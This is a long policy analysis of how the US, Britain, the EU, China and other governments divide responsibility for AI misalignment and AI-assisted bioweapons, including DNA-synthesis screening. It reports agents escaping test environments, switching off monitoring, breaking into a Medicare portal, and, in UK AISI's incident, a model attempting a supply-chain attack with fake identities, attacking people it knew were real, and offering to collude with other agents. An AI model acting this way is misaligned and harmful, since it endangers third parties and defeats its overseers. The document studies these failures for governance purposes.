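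In early November the Associated Press asked the White House about CAISI. The White House did not answer the specific questions and pointed instead to the task force and the study it had commissioned. The administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping to the accord.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton would know the model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar organization for American stockbrokers. That organization can fine its members and expel them from the industry, and the commission backs it with its own legal powers. An AI version would need comparable powers and government backing to enforce its standards.

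Clayton's office has no general power over American AI companies, so existing legal authority does little to explain why an intelligence chief leads the task force. Of the four officials who lead the group, only Ferguson heads an agency that routinely investigates businesses. The September incidents help explain the timing. Presidential control explains more about the structure, since the group answers directly to the president and his chief of staff. Choosing an intelligence chief also fits the view of AI as a security threat, though in his announcement Trump stressed American leadership and improving people's lives more than danger.

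Suppose a developer discovers, a week before release, that its new model sometimes switches off its monitoring software. The NSA may already have the model, but the NSA's benchmark would show only how well the model hacks. CAISI might be able to study the behavior, but it could not stop the release. The Defense Department could refuse to use the model until the developer fixed it, and Michael's reporting system, once it exists, could receive a warning. Nobody in the federal government would be responsible for deciding whether the model was safe enough to sell.

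### The case for White House control, and the case against

The White House official who described the plan to move CAISI's senior staff told The Information that coordinating with the Commerce Department had been difficult and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions about AI. The official had an interest in defending the plan, but the June documents support the argument. The NSA director must consult Kratsios and Cairncross before deciding that a model is covered, and the two also review the test methods under NSPM-11. The commerce secretary has no part in either step. Staff who report to Kratsios and Cairncross could bring CAISI's findings into both.

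Supporters also hope that the move would give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center could use the prominence, because its acting director also has to run the rest of NIST. More money is less likely, because Congress controls federal spending and an informal reporting line adds nothing to the center's $10 million budget. Losing three senior people might also hurt a center that small.

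Critics worry that the White House will politicize the center's decisions, or that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy. The danger may be greater for misalignment than for hacking, because findings about misalignment leave more room for interpretation. If a model takes over 40 machines on a practice network, officials will find the number hard to dispute. But when a model switches off a monitor, officials who want a reassuring answer can describe it as overeager or confused by bad instructions rather than misaligned.

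But the center already had little independence. The government could fire its director within days, and the president can fire the commerce secretary at any time. The center had stopped publishing its research by August, before anyone reported a plan to move its staff, though Kratsios and Cairncross may have been co-managing it for months by then. Moving the senior staff would make that political control more direct.

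The center could work closely with the White House and still have some protection if Congress, for example, gave its director a fixed term and required it to publish its unclassified findings. It currently has neither safeguard, and its staff can be drawn into the White House.

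## Who handles misalignment in Britain, the European Union, China and elsewhere?

Britain has an institute that studies misalignment openly but can't compel a company to do anything about it. The European Union can fine companies, but lawyers disagree about whether its law covers the tests in which AI agents have escaped. In China, several regulators share responsibility for misalignment, and their binding rules mostly concern what chatbots tell the public.

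### Britain breaks up its technology ministry

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology within days. Rishi Sunak had created the department three years earlier, when he was prime minister. According to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), Sunak wanted technology to be represented in cabinet directly, not through a department with other priorities.

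*Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet dated July 22, is the official account of where each responsibility went. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government. Science and innovation went to the business department, and online safety to the culture department. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which contains a new AI Taskforce.

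Ball puts UK AISI under that new office, while the fact sheet lists it under the Cabinet Office. The difference is small in practice, because the new office combines the prime minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office.

The transfer looks more like one part of a new prime minister's reorganization than a decision about misalignment. The reasons officials gave had little to do with danger: the taskforce was to direct the government's overall AI strategy and find opportunities for growth, prosperity and better public services. UK AISI's testing accident can't have prompted the move, because the institute detected the accident six days after the fact sheet appeared.

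The reorganization was slow. One consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. On September 10, MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported that the government had still not settled which departments would handle a few policy areas. At the end of November, UK AISI's website still described the institute as part of the abolished ministry.

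Ball's larger worry is that Burnham divided AI policy among so many departments that nobody can take charge of it. That is fair for AI policy in general. The business department, for example, got AI adoption in the economy, and the culture department got the government's AI incubator. But the main people responsible for misalignment are now close together in government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends cabinet and has posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Jade Leung, previously the prime minister's AI adviser and UK AISI's chief technology officer, became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She gave up her full-time roles for personal reasons, so the government had to find a new AI adviser.

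### A mandate without a statute

Ministers set UK AISI's mandate, and its emphasis has shifted with their decisions. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. All his examples involve people misusing AI, whether for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud or child sexual abuse.

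The institute kept studying misalignment anyway. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the government was coordinating its preparations for loss of control. Narayan pointed to UK AISI's research and said that many experts took the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By October the institute was publishing its own definition of alignment, which includes a model respecting the limits it has been given.

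In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and instead wants to help the industry agree on good practice.

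In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors. Britain's position on AI is closer to the reverse, since UK AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but no law for them to enforce.

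### The institute's own accident

On July 28, 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. It had been giving AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted on the live internet against real people and organizations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

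The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages and files to people and their coding tools to get them to run harmful code. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Others found the notes and used the accounts and files it had left. The institute believes nobody was harmed.

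The testers had made this easier. They had allowed internet access to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have, and had switched off the filters that block malicious hacking. They hadn't told the agents to avoid the open internet or to leave people alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. The challenge was also close to impossible, which may have pushed the agents toward stranger methods.

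To find out whether this was misalignment or a badly designed test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated copies of the original test for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. That finding is hard to interpret on its own, because the people in the copies really were simulated. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, which is difficult to blame on the test alone. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

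UK AISI disclosed the incident quickly. Muncaster's article about the institute's technical report appeared on August 5, eight days after the incident was detected. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around October 1. By then it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. Three weeks after resuming, it published the investigation into the model's behavior.

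However, the institute was investigating itself. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped with the repairs. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic separately analysed the model, but Anthropic had built it. By contrast, neither the airline nor the manufacturer would lead the official inquiry into an air crash.

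Members of Parliament had more trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained on September 7 that his committee had asked in July to meet UK AISI and waited almost two months for an answer. The institute then offered a date when members would be away.

### From incidents toward a law

On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting rules applied to incidents like the summer's other escapes and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

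Three days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *Artificial intelligence update* (HCWS314), Narayan (2026) grouped UK AISI's accident with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. All had happened in testing or development environments, some of which were misconfigured. In his view, existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He added that the organizations the agents reached had met their countries' cybersecurity standards. If both points are right, it falls to developers or testers to prevent these accidents, since the victims' ordinary precautions didn't stop them.

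Most of the action Narayan announced was about defense and recovery. The government had committed £115 million to two programs, one on AI and biological security and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. The money came through the Defence Investment Plan, although the institute that studies misalignment stayed civilian. Narayan promised nothing definite on new rules for developers, writing in a September 23 letter to Byrne's committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

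The first sign of a statute came on October 12, when the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It said the government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the wider rules around it, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. The government would also look at how organizations could report near misses, while UK AISI and the NCSC worked out how to respond when an agent causes a major incident.

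The bill addresses misalignment only indirectly, through the security of essential services and some of their suppliers. A new duty might help a hospital or power company keep out a runaway agent, or report one, without requiring anything of the company that trained it. The bill also covers data centers, so it might affect some developers through the buildings where they run their models. But by the end of November the government had described only one planned amendment, on whether to review the bill's coverage of government services.

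By then UK AISI had given the prime minister a much stronger warning. Its two directors wrote to him on November 29 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Their main conclusion, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

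The directors' evidence included a measurement of the length of hacking tasks that AI could finish alone, which had once doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But whether people will keep control of such models is a matter of judgment, and the directors presented it that way.

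Burnham asked UK AISI to publish the letter and quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its principles would include that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and that outside experts can check developers' work. For now he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help.

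A testing institute that can get its warning to the prime minister and into the newspapers within two days has real influence. But that influence depends on the prime minister's interest in the subject, and a successor could ignore the same warning.

### The European Union: a named risk and a disputed exemption

The European Union had a law covering misalignment before the escapes of 2026. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

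The act's preamble refers to problems of control and of alignment with human intent, but its main articles don't mention loss of control. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code lists misalignment, deception and resistance to having goals modified among the possible causes of loss of control.

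Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the act, but must show some other way that it complies.

The EU AI Office, part of the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, supervises these models using powers that the act gives to the Commission as a whole. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

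The escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were an early test of these powers. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

Some lawyers think the act doesn't apply to such cases, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Without this exclusion, a laboratory might need to satisfy a regulator before it could find out whether an experimental model was dangerous. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

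The Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory test when the agent gets into somebody else's computers. The companies could reply, with good reason, that an agent getting out by accident isn't real-world testing either. The act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on whether it meets the act's requirements.

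The Commission has two other arguments. Under the act's preamble, developers of the riskiest models should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, which could include the period before release. If a company was testing a model it already sold, the testing happened after the model reached the market. The second argument seems stronger, but it applies only to models already on sale. For a model that nobody outside the company had used, the lawyers' reading fits the text better.

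If every incident that Narayan described to Parliament arose in testing or development, a broad reading of the exemption would prevent the Commission from policing loss of control in the only settings where it has been seen so far, though the Commission could still police it elsewhere.

### China: several regulators and an association

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and is also an office of the Communist Party, comes closest to leading on AI safety. In 2023 it issued rules for generative AI with six other bodies, including the industry and science ministries and the Ministry of Public Security. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion.

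These assessments look for the kinds of risks listed in a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The standard has 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses. A model could do well on all 31 and still deceive the people supervising it. The most developed government tests in both China and the United States, where the NSA's benchmark measures hacking, are for risks other than misalignment.

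Loss of control appears in Chinese policy, mostly in non-binding documents. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* includes preventing loss of control among its principles. A standards committee and China's computer emergency center published it in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. An earlier edition described the risk of AI systems copying themselves, acquiring resources and trying to take control from people. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, is binding and mentions AI for the first time. It calls for stronger risk monitoring and security supervision, but it covers AI's risks only in general terms and sets no test for misalignment.

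China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and organizes its technical standards. In August 2025 it also published draft rules for ethics reviews of AI projects, which had mainly been the Ministry of Science and Technology's responsibility. The science ministry's 2023 rules already required outside experts to conduct a second review of highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. This is about as close as China's binding rules come to addressing misalignment. The Ministry of Public Security investigates computer crime, so it could handle a case in which an AI agent escaped and broke into a network, whatever the reason for the escape. The Ministry of State Security deals with foreign spying.

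The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in Paris in February 2025, acts as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies, including Tsinghua University and an academy under the industry ministry. Some of its members study loss of control, and foreign institutes can talk to it. It has no authority over developers, so a foreign official who wanted to know whether China would restrict a dangerous model would have to ask the regulators.

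The 2023 rules also have an exemption like the European one. They don't apply to organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover a failure inside a developer's laboratory.

### Six other institutes and a break-in at Medicare

Every government in the table set up its institute between 2024 and early 2026 and put it under a ministry for industry, science or digital affairs.

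| Country | Where the founders put the institute | Ministry above it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Economy, trade and industry |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Science and information technology |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Digital development, through the media and communications authority |
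| Canada | Federal industry department, with research at outside institutes | Innovation, science and economic development |
| India | A network of universities and other partners | Electronics and information technology |
| Australia | Federal industry department | Industry, science and resources |

These ministries had engineers and knew the companies, so the choice fits the idea that governments look for existing expertise. It also means the same minister is often responsible for both warning about AI and attracting AI investment.

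South Korea is unusual in backing its institute with a law. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to impose none for at least the first year. South Korea also named loss of control among the risks when it opened its institute. India's first projects mostly covered other topics, such as bias and deepfake detection.

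In May 2026, UK AISI announced that it was deepening its partnership with Australia's institute. The institute was still new in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of the break-in until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to a November article in Information Age.

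The prime minister spoke for the government, but the case fell within the work of several agencies. Services Australia administers Medicare. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, helps organizations deal with break-ins, and the privacy commissioner takes over if personal information gets out. It is less clear which of them led the response. The directorate's cybersecurity website now has guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*, so the intelligence agency has taken up at least part of the problem. The AI Safety Institute could help explain why the agent did it, but it has no power to make OpenAI answer.

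The delay limited Australia's response more than the choice of agency did. For about three months, no official in any Australian department could investigate. UK AISI, by comparison, told the public about its own accident in eight days.

### The same model in different countries

Suppose again that a developer finds, a week before release, that its new model sometimes switches off its monitoring software. In Britain it could ask UK AISI for help. Narayan has told companies not to release a system whose risks they can't adequately control, but he couldn't stop the release. In the European Union, a company that had signed the code would have to assess the behavior as a possible loss-of-control risk and report on it to the EU AI Office. The Commission could then require changes or take the model off the market. In China the model might pass its security assessment, because the standard mainly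 covers what a model tells its users, though officials who heard about the problem could still hold up the registration. In Japan, Singapore, Canada, India and Australia, each country's institute could offer advice.

These bodies' powers depend little on their parent ministries. UK AISI moved from a technology ministry to the center of government and gained access to the prime minister, but no new legal powers. The EU AI Office is several levels down in a department for communications and technology, but has the strongest powers of any of these bodies because legislators wrote them into the AI Act.

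## Who handles the use of AI to make biological weapons?

Governments were guarding against biological weapons long before chatbots existed, so more agencies were already responsible for this risk than for misalignment. Someone trying to make such a weapon with AI's help would need a model, biological material and somewhere to work. If they succeeded, health services would have to contain the outbreak. A government can act at each of these points, and most governments make a different body responsible for each.

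| Point of action | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | CAISI leads voluntary tests, with security agencies and national laboratories | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Cyberspace Administration |
| The sale of synthetic DNA | White House science office sets policy; NIST checks the screening; FBI receives reports | Technology ministry, until its abolition in July 2026 | National authorities, under a law still in draft | No national screening rule |
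| The laboratory | Health and agriculture departments; agencies that fund research | Health and Safety Executive; Home Office for the security of dangerous pathogens | National authorities, under EU directives | National Health Commission; agriculture ministry |
| The outbreak | Health department; homeland security helps with detection | UK Health Security Agency | National health ministries, with support from EU agencies | National Health Commission; disease-control administration |

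### Old laws for a new route

After somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators in 2001, Congress tightened control of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. A laboratory needs federal authorization to hold one, and the health and agriculture departments enforce the rules. The Commerce Department controls exports of many of the same organisms and their genetic material. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a system for checking DNA orders developed around these controls. Suppliers that formed a consortium in 2006 worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious customers, and in 2010 the health department published its first guidance on screening.

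When the Biden administration wanted to test AI models for biological risks, it could draw on people who had spent their careers on the subject, whereas misalignment had no list of dangerous models and no police unit responsible for it. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor formed a task force on AI and national security with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health.

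The older agencies also brought habits of secrecy. UK AISI could publish a long account of how Mythos 5 misbehaved because it would not help anyone repeat the damage. In biology, the details that let outside scientists check a test may also help an attacker. Even a list of dangerous DNA sequences is sensitive. When the health department revised its guidance in 2022 and 2023, suppliers and researchers broadly supported a central database of them to check orders against, but some warned that publishing it would be hazardous.

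These laws mostly control materials and the people who handle them. Inspectors can check what is in a laboratory's freezer but have no similar right to examine a chatbot. Many of the rules also depend on lists of known organisms. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that AI-designed sequences could quickly make such lists obsolete.

The government moved slowly even with experienced agencies. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and a rule that researchers spend federal money only with suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because it was easier to update than a law, but they did not update it for 13 years. The funding condition first appeared in 2024, as part of the Biden administration's work on AI.

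### Testing the model

The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test models for biological risks together with "other agencies with relevant expertise", according to the text in AGORA. CAISI needs their expertise because it is part of NIST, which is mainly a measurement agency.

The Energy Department, the least obvious of these partners, runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. The laboratories have biologists, powerful computers and buildings where people can do classified work. In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos, one of the laboratories, announced a study of how well a model could help people with ordinary laboratory tasks. The Federation of American Scientists memo on a larger CAISI suggests that the center borrow the laboratories' classified computers until it has its own. The laboratories can do the testing, but they have no authority over AI companies.

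Executive Order 14409 did little for biological testing, because a model that was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model even if it were very useful to someone making a biological weapon.

The government also learns about biological risks from AI companies. OpenAI has held several briefings with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarizes an August 2026 Washington Post report. The company also invited more than 50 government experts to a biodefense meeting in July 2025. Such briefings are useful, but the company decides what they include.

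Britain has published more. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a study in which people without expert training had to plan a difficult laboratory procedure involving viruses. Those who used an AI model were almost five times as likely to produce a feasible plan as those who had only the internet. The institute did not publish the plans or identify the models.

A feasible plan is still a long way from a weapon, because laboratory work takes manual skill and beginners ruin experiments even with good instructions. But the study measured whether the model narrows the gap between a beginner and an expert, which a biology quiz doesn't measure. Because the models aren't named, readers can't tell whether one company's safeguards worked better than another's.

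The European Union's code of practice covers biological weapons as well as loss of control. The AI Act's disputed exemption for research and testing matters much less for weapons, because misuse by customers normally happens after the company has released the model. China's non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological weapons.

### What happened to the American rules on synthetic DNA

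Companies make DNA to order from a sequence a customer sends, and a benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make its own. Screening means comparing the order with sequences known to be dangerous and checking who the customer is. Mehta and Hopkins call DNA synthesis the main chokepoint for stopping misuse because it turns a computer design into physical material.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI divided the work on screening among three agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would write a framework, NIST would develop technical standards with the industry, and the Department of Homeland Security would test whether the screening worked. OSTP issued the framework in April 2024. Starting in April 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders. A stricter second stage was due on October 13, 2026, according to *A risk-based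 framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

Then Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office, which cast doubt on the DNA screening framework. Screening had bipartisan support and little to do with the disputes over the rest of Biden's AI policy, but the framework was vulnerable because its authority came from an order on AI. The select-agent rules, which rest on statutes, stayed in force after the change of president.

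On May 5, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The AI Action Plan, released that July, called for requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers with robust screening, and for enforcing this rather than relying on suppliers' own assurances. It also called for OSTP to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, since no single supplier sees everything a customer buys.

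The August deadline passed without a new framework. The health department's web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that an update would follow once the replacement was available. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, still could not determine whether OSTP had finished the replacement, according to Legis1 (2026).

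The White House issued the new policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main parts. Suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. The screeners report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

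NIST will also try to defeat the screening, a job similar to the one Biden's order gave Homeland Security. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, a year after the second stage of Biden's framework would have begun.

The new policy is in several ways stronger than the one it replaced. The White House told The Washington Post that Biden's version was limited and that officials had been working on biological policy for more than a year. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, says Stanford's Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also worried that NIST had a lot to do quickly and might not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

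Its largest gap is that it covers only people and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

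OSTP can't close that gap by itself because its policy works through conditions on grants, but Congress could. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to private customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them, with the Commerce Department writing binding rules and NIST testing the screeners. Mandatory screening also has support outside Congress. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for it in June, and the signatories included scientists and former White House officials. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

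### Screening in Britain, Europe and China

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance (used in Britain), conditions on public funding (used in the United States) and a law that binds every supplier (proposed by the European Commission).

Britain's technology ministry published the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in October 2024. The ministry was still handling screening in February 2026, when *Genetics* (Vallance, 2026) answered a question in Parliament about a think tank's study of the costs and benefits of screening. The ministry has since been abolished, and the business department, which took over science and innovation, is the most likely to handle screening now. In August, people familiar with the plans said ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons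 or an amendment to existing laws that would require screening, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union. National authorities would audit the suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the European Union to adopt the act in 2027.

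According to Mehta and Hopkins, China is the largest market without national guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to an international industry group and have said that they screen their orders. American policy gives Chinese suppliers another reason to screen. Buyers in the United States account for about 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies must meet American conditions to sell to federally funded customers. Chinese suppliers may therefore follow American screening rules before China issues its own, although those that sell only inside China don't face this pressure.

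### Between the model and the DNA order

The 15-month delay shows how little CAISI, which tests models, can do about the next step, the supply of DNA. If CAISI had found in early 2026 that a new model made it much easier for a beginner to work with a dangerous virus, it could have told the developer and the White House. But it had no power to make DNA suppliers more careful, and OSTP had not yet decided what they should do.

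The delay had several possible causes. By the end of Biden's term, about 30 people worked on biosecurity at the White House. Trump's administration cut the team, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to The Jerusalem Post. That probably slowed the new policy, though officials also chose to write a more demanding one, which takes longer. Mehta and Hopkins add that cuts to the health department's staff and budget stalled important biosecurity work there, so the department that wrote the original guidance was poorly placed to take over.

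Since November, NIST has had both jobs, because CAISI is part of it. That should make it easier for the people who test models to tell the people who test screeners what to look for. But CAISI deals with AI companies that volunteer, and the screening policy binds researchers who take federal money, so neither covers someone who uses a model that CAISI never tested and buys from a private supplier that doesn't screen.

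Britain's experience suggests that putting AI testing and screening guidance under one ministry does not guarantee progress. Both were in the same ministry when UK AISI published its results in December 2025, but eight months later screening was still voluntary and ministers were still considering a law. UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may have separated the two further. The European Union has always divided these responsibilities. The Commission's communications and technology department supervises the models, its health department drafted the Biotech Act, and national authorities would enforce it.

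### The laboratory and the outbreak

Executive Order 14292 also gave OSTP 120 days to replace the policy on dangerous research. The new policy came out in July 2026, about ten months late. It stops federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Work done entirely on a computer, including designing a new agent, is exempt unless it involves an "entity of concern". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

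The exemption protects much useful research, including vaccine design. It also means that the laboratory rules don't apply to a dangerous design until somebody plans to build it. OSTP is to bring agencies together to monitor AI in biology, which might show whether the exemption covers the right work.

The health department leads the medical response to an outbreak, and Homeland Security works on detecting biological agents. In *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*, Graham (2026) reports that new technology is forcing Homeland Security to rethink its methods. The administration had already broken up parts of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. It also closed the White House pandemic office and, despite a year of warnings about AI, reopened it only in the spring of 2026, after an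 Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) calls on the president to rebuild more of this capacity and update the national strategies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the present system cannot detect or respond to certain kinds of threat.

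### Security agencies or health agencies?

The first argument for giving this work to security agencies is that attackers, unlike natural viruses, try to avoid detection, and intelligence services and police are used to such opponents. They know what other states' weapons programs are doing, they can investigate a suspicious buyer, and their staff already have the clearances for classified tests. They also tend to have money. Britain, for example, is paying for its new program on AI and biological security through the Defence Investment Plan. In the United States, a former health official who led the effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines quickly now works on AI and biodefense at the Pentagon.

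Health agencies have a different advantage, in that most of their work is useful whatever caused the outbreak. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparations, which help against both natural and deliberate epidemics. Health officials also know the laboratories and need researchers to report accidents, and a scientist may be slower to report one to the FBI. Similarly, Epstein and colleagues note that reporting a customer to the police can damage the trust on which a supplier's business depends.

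A 2004 law shows how putting security first can go wrong. Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, but defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the harmless relative used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA suppliers feared that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious crime, and the government's own advisory board recommended repeal. Involving more biologists in the drafting might have prevented the mistake. The health department's record is not much better, since it relied on voluntary screening of DNA orders for over a decade.

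Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that AI companies' voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments should agree on clear triggers for action before a crisis. This proposal would need both security and health agencies. A security agency might be the first to know that a model had passed a dangerous threshold, but hospitals and vaccine makers would need to know in time to prepare. If the result stayed classified, they might never be warned.

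*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that preparing for an attack helps deter one, because a country able to withstand an attack is a less attractive target. That seems right for an enemy state or a group with a political goal. It would do less to discourage someone who simply wanted to kill people, so in that case stopping the order for DNA matters more.

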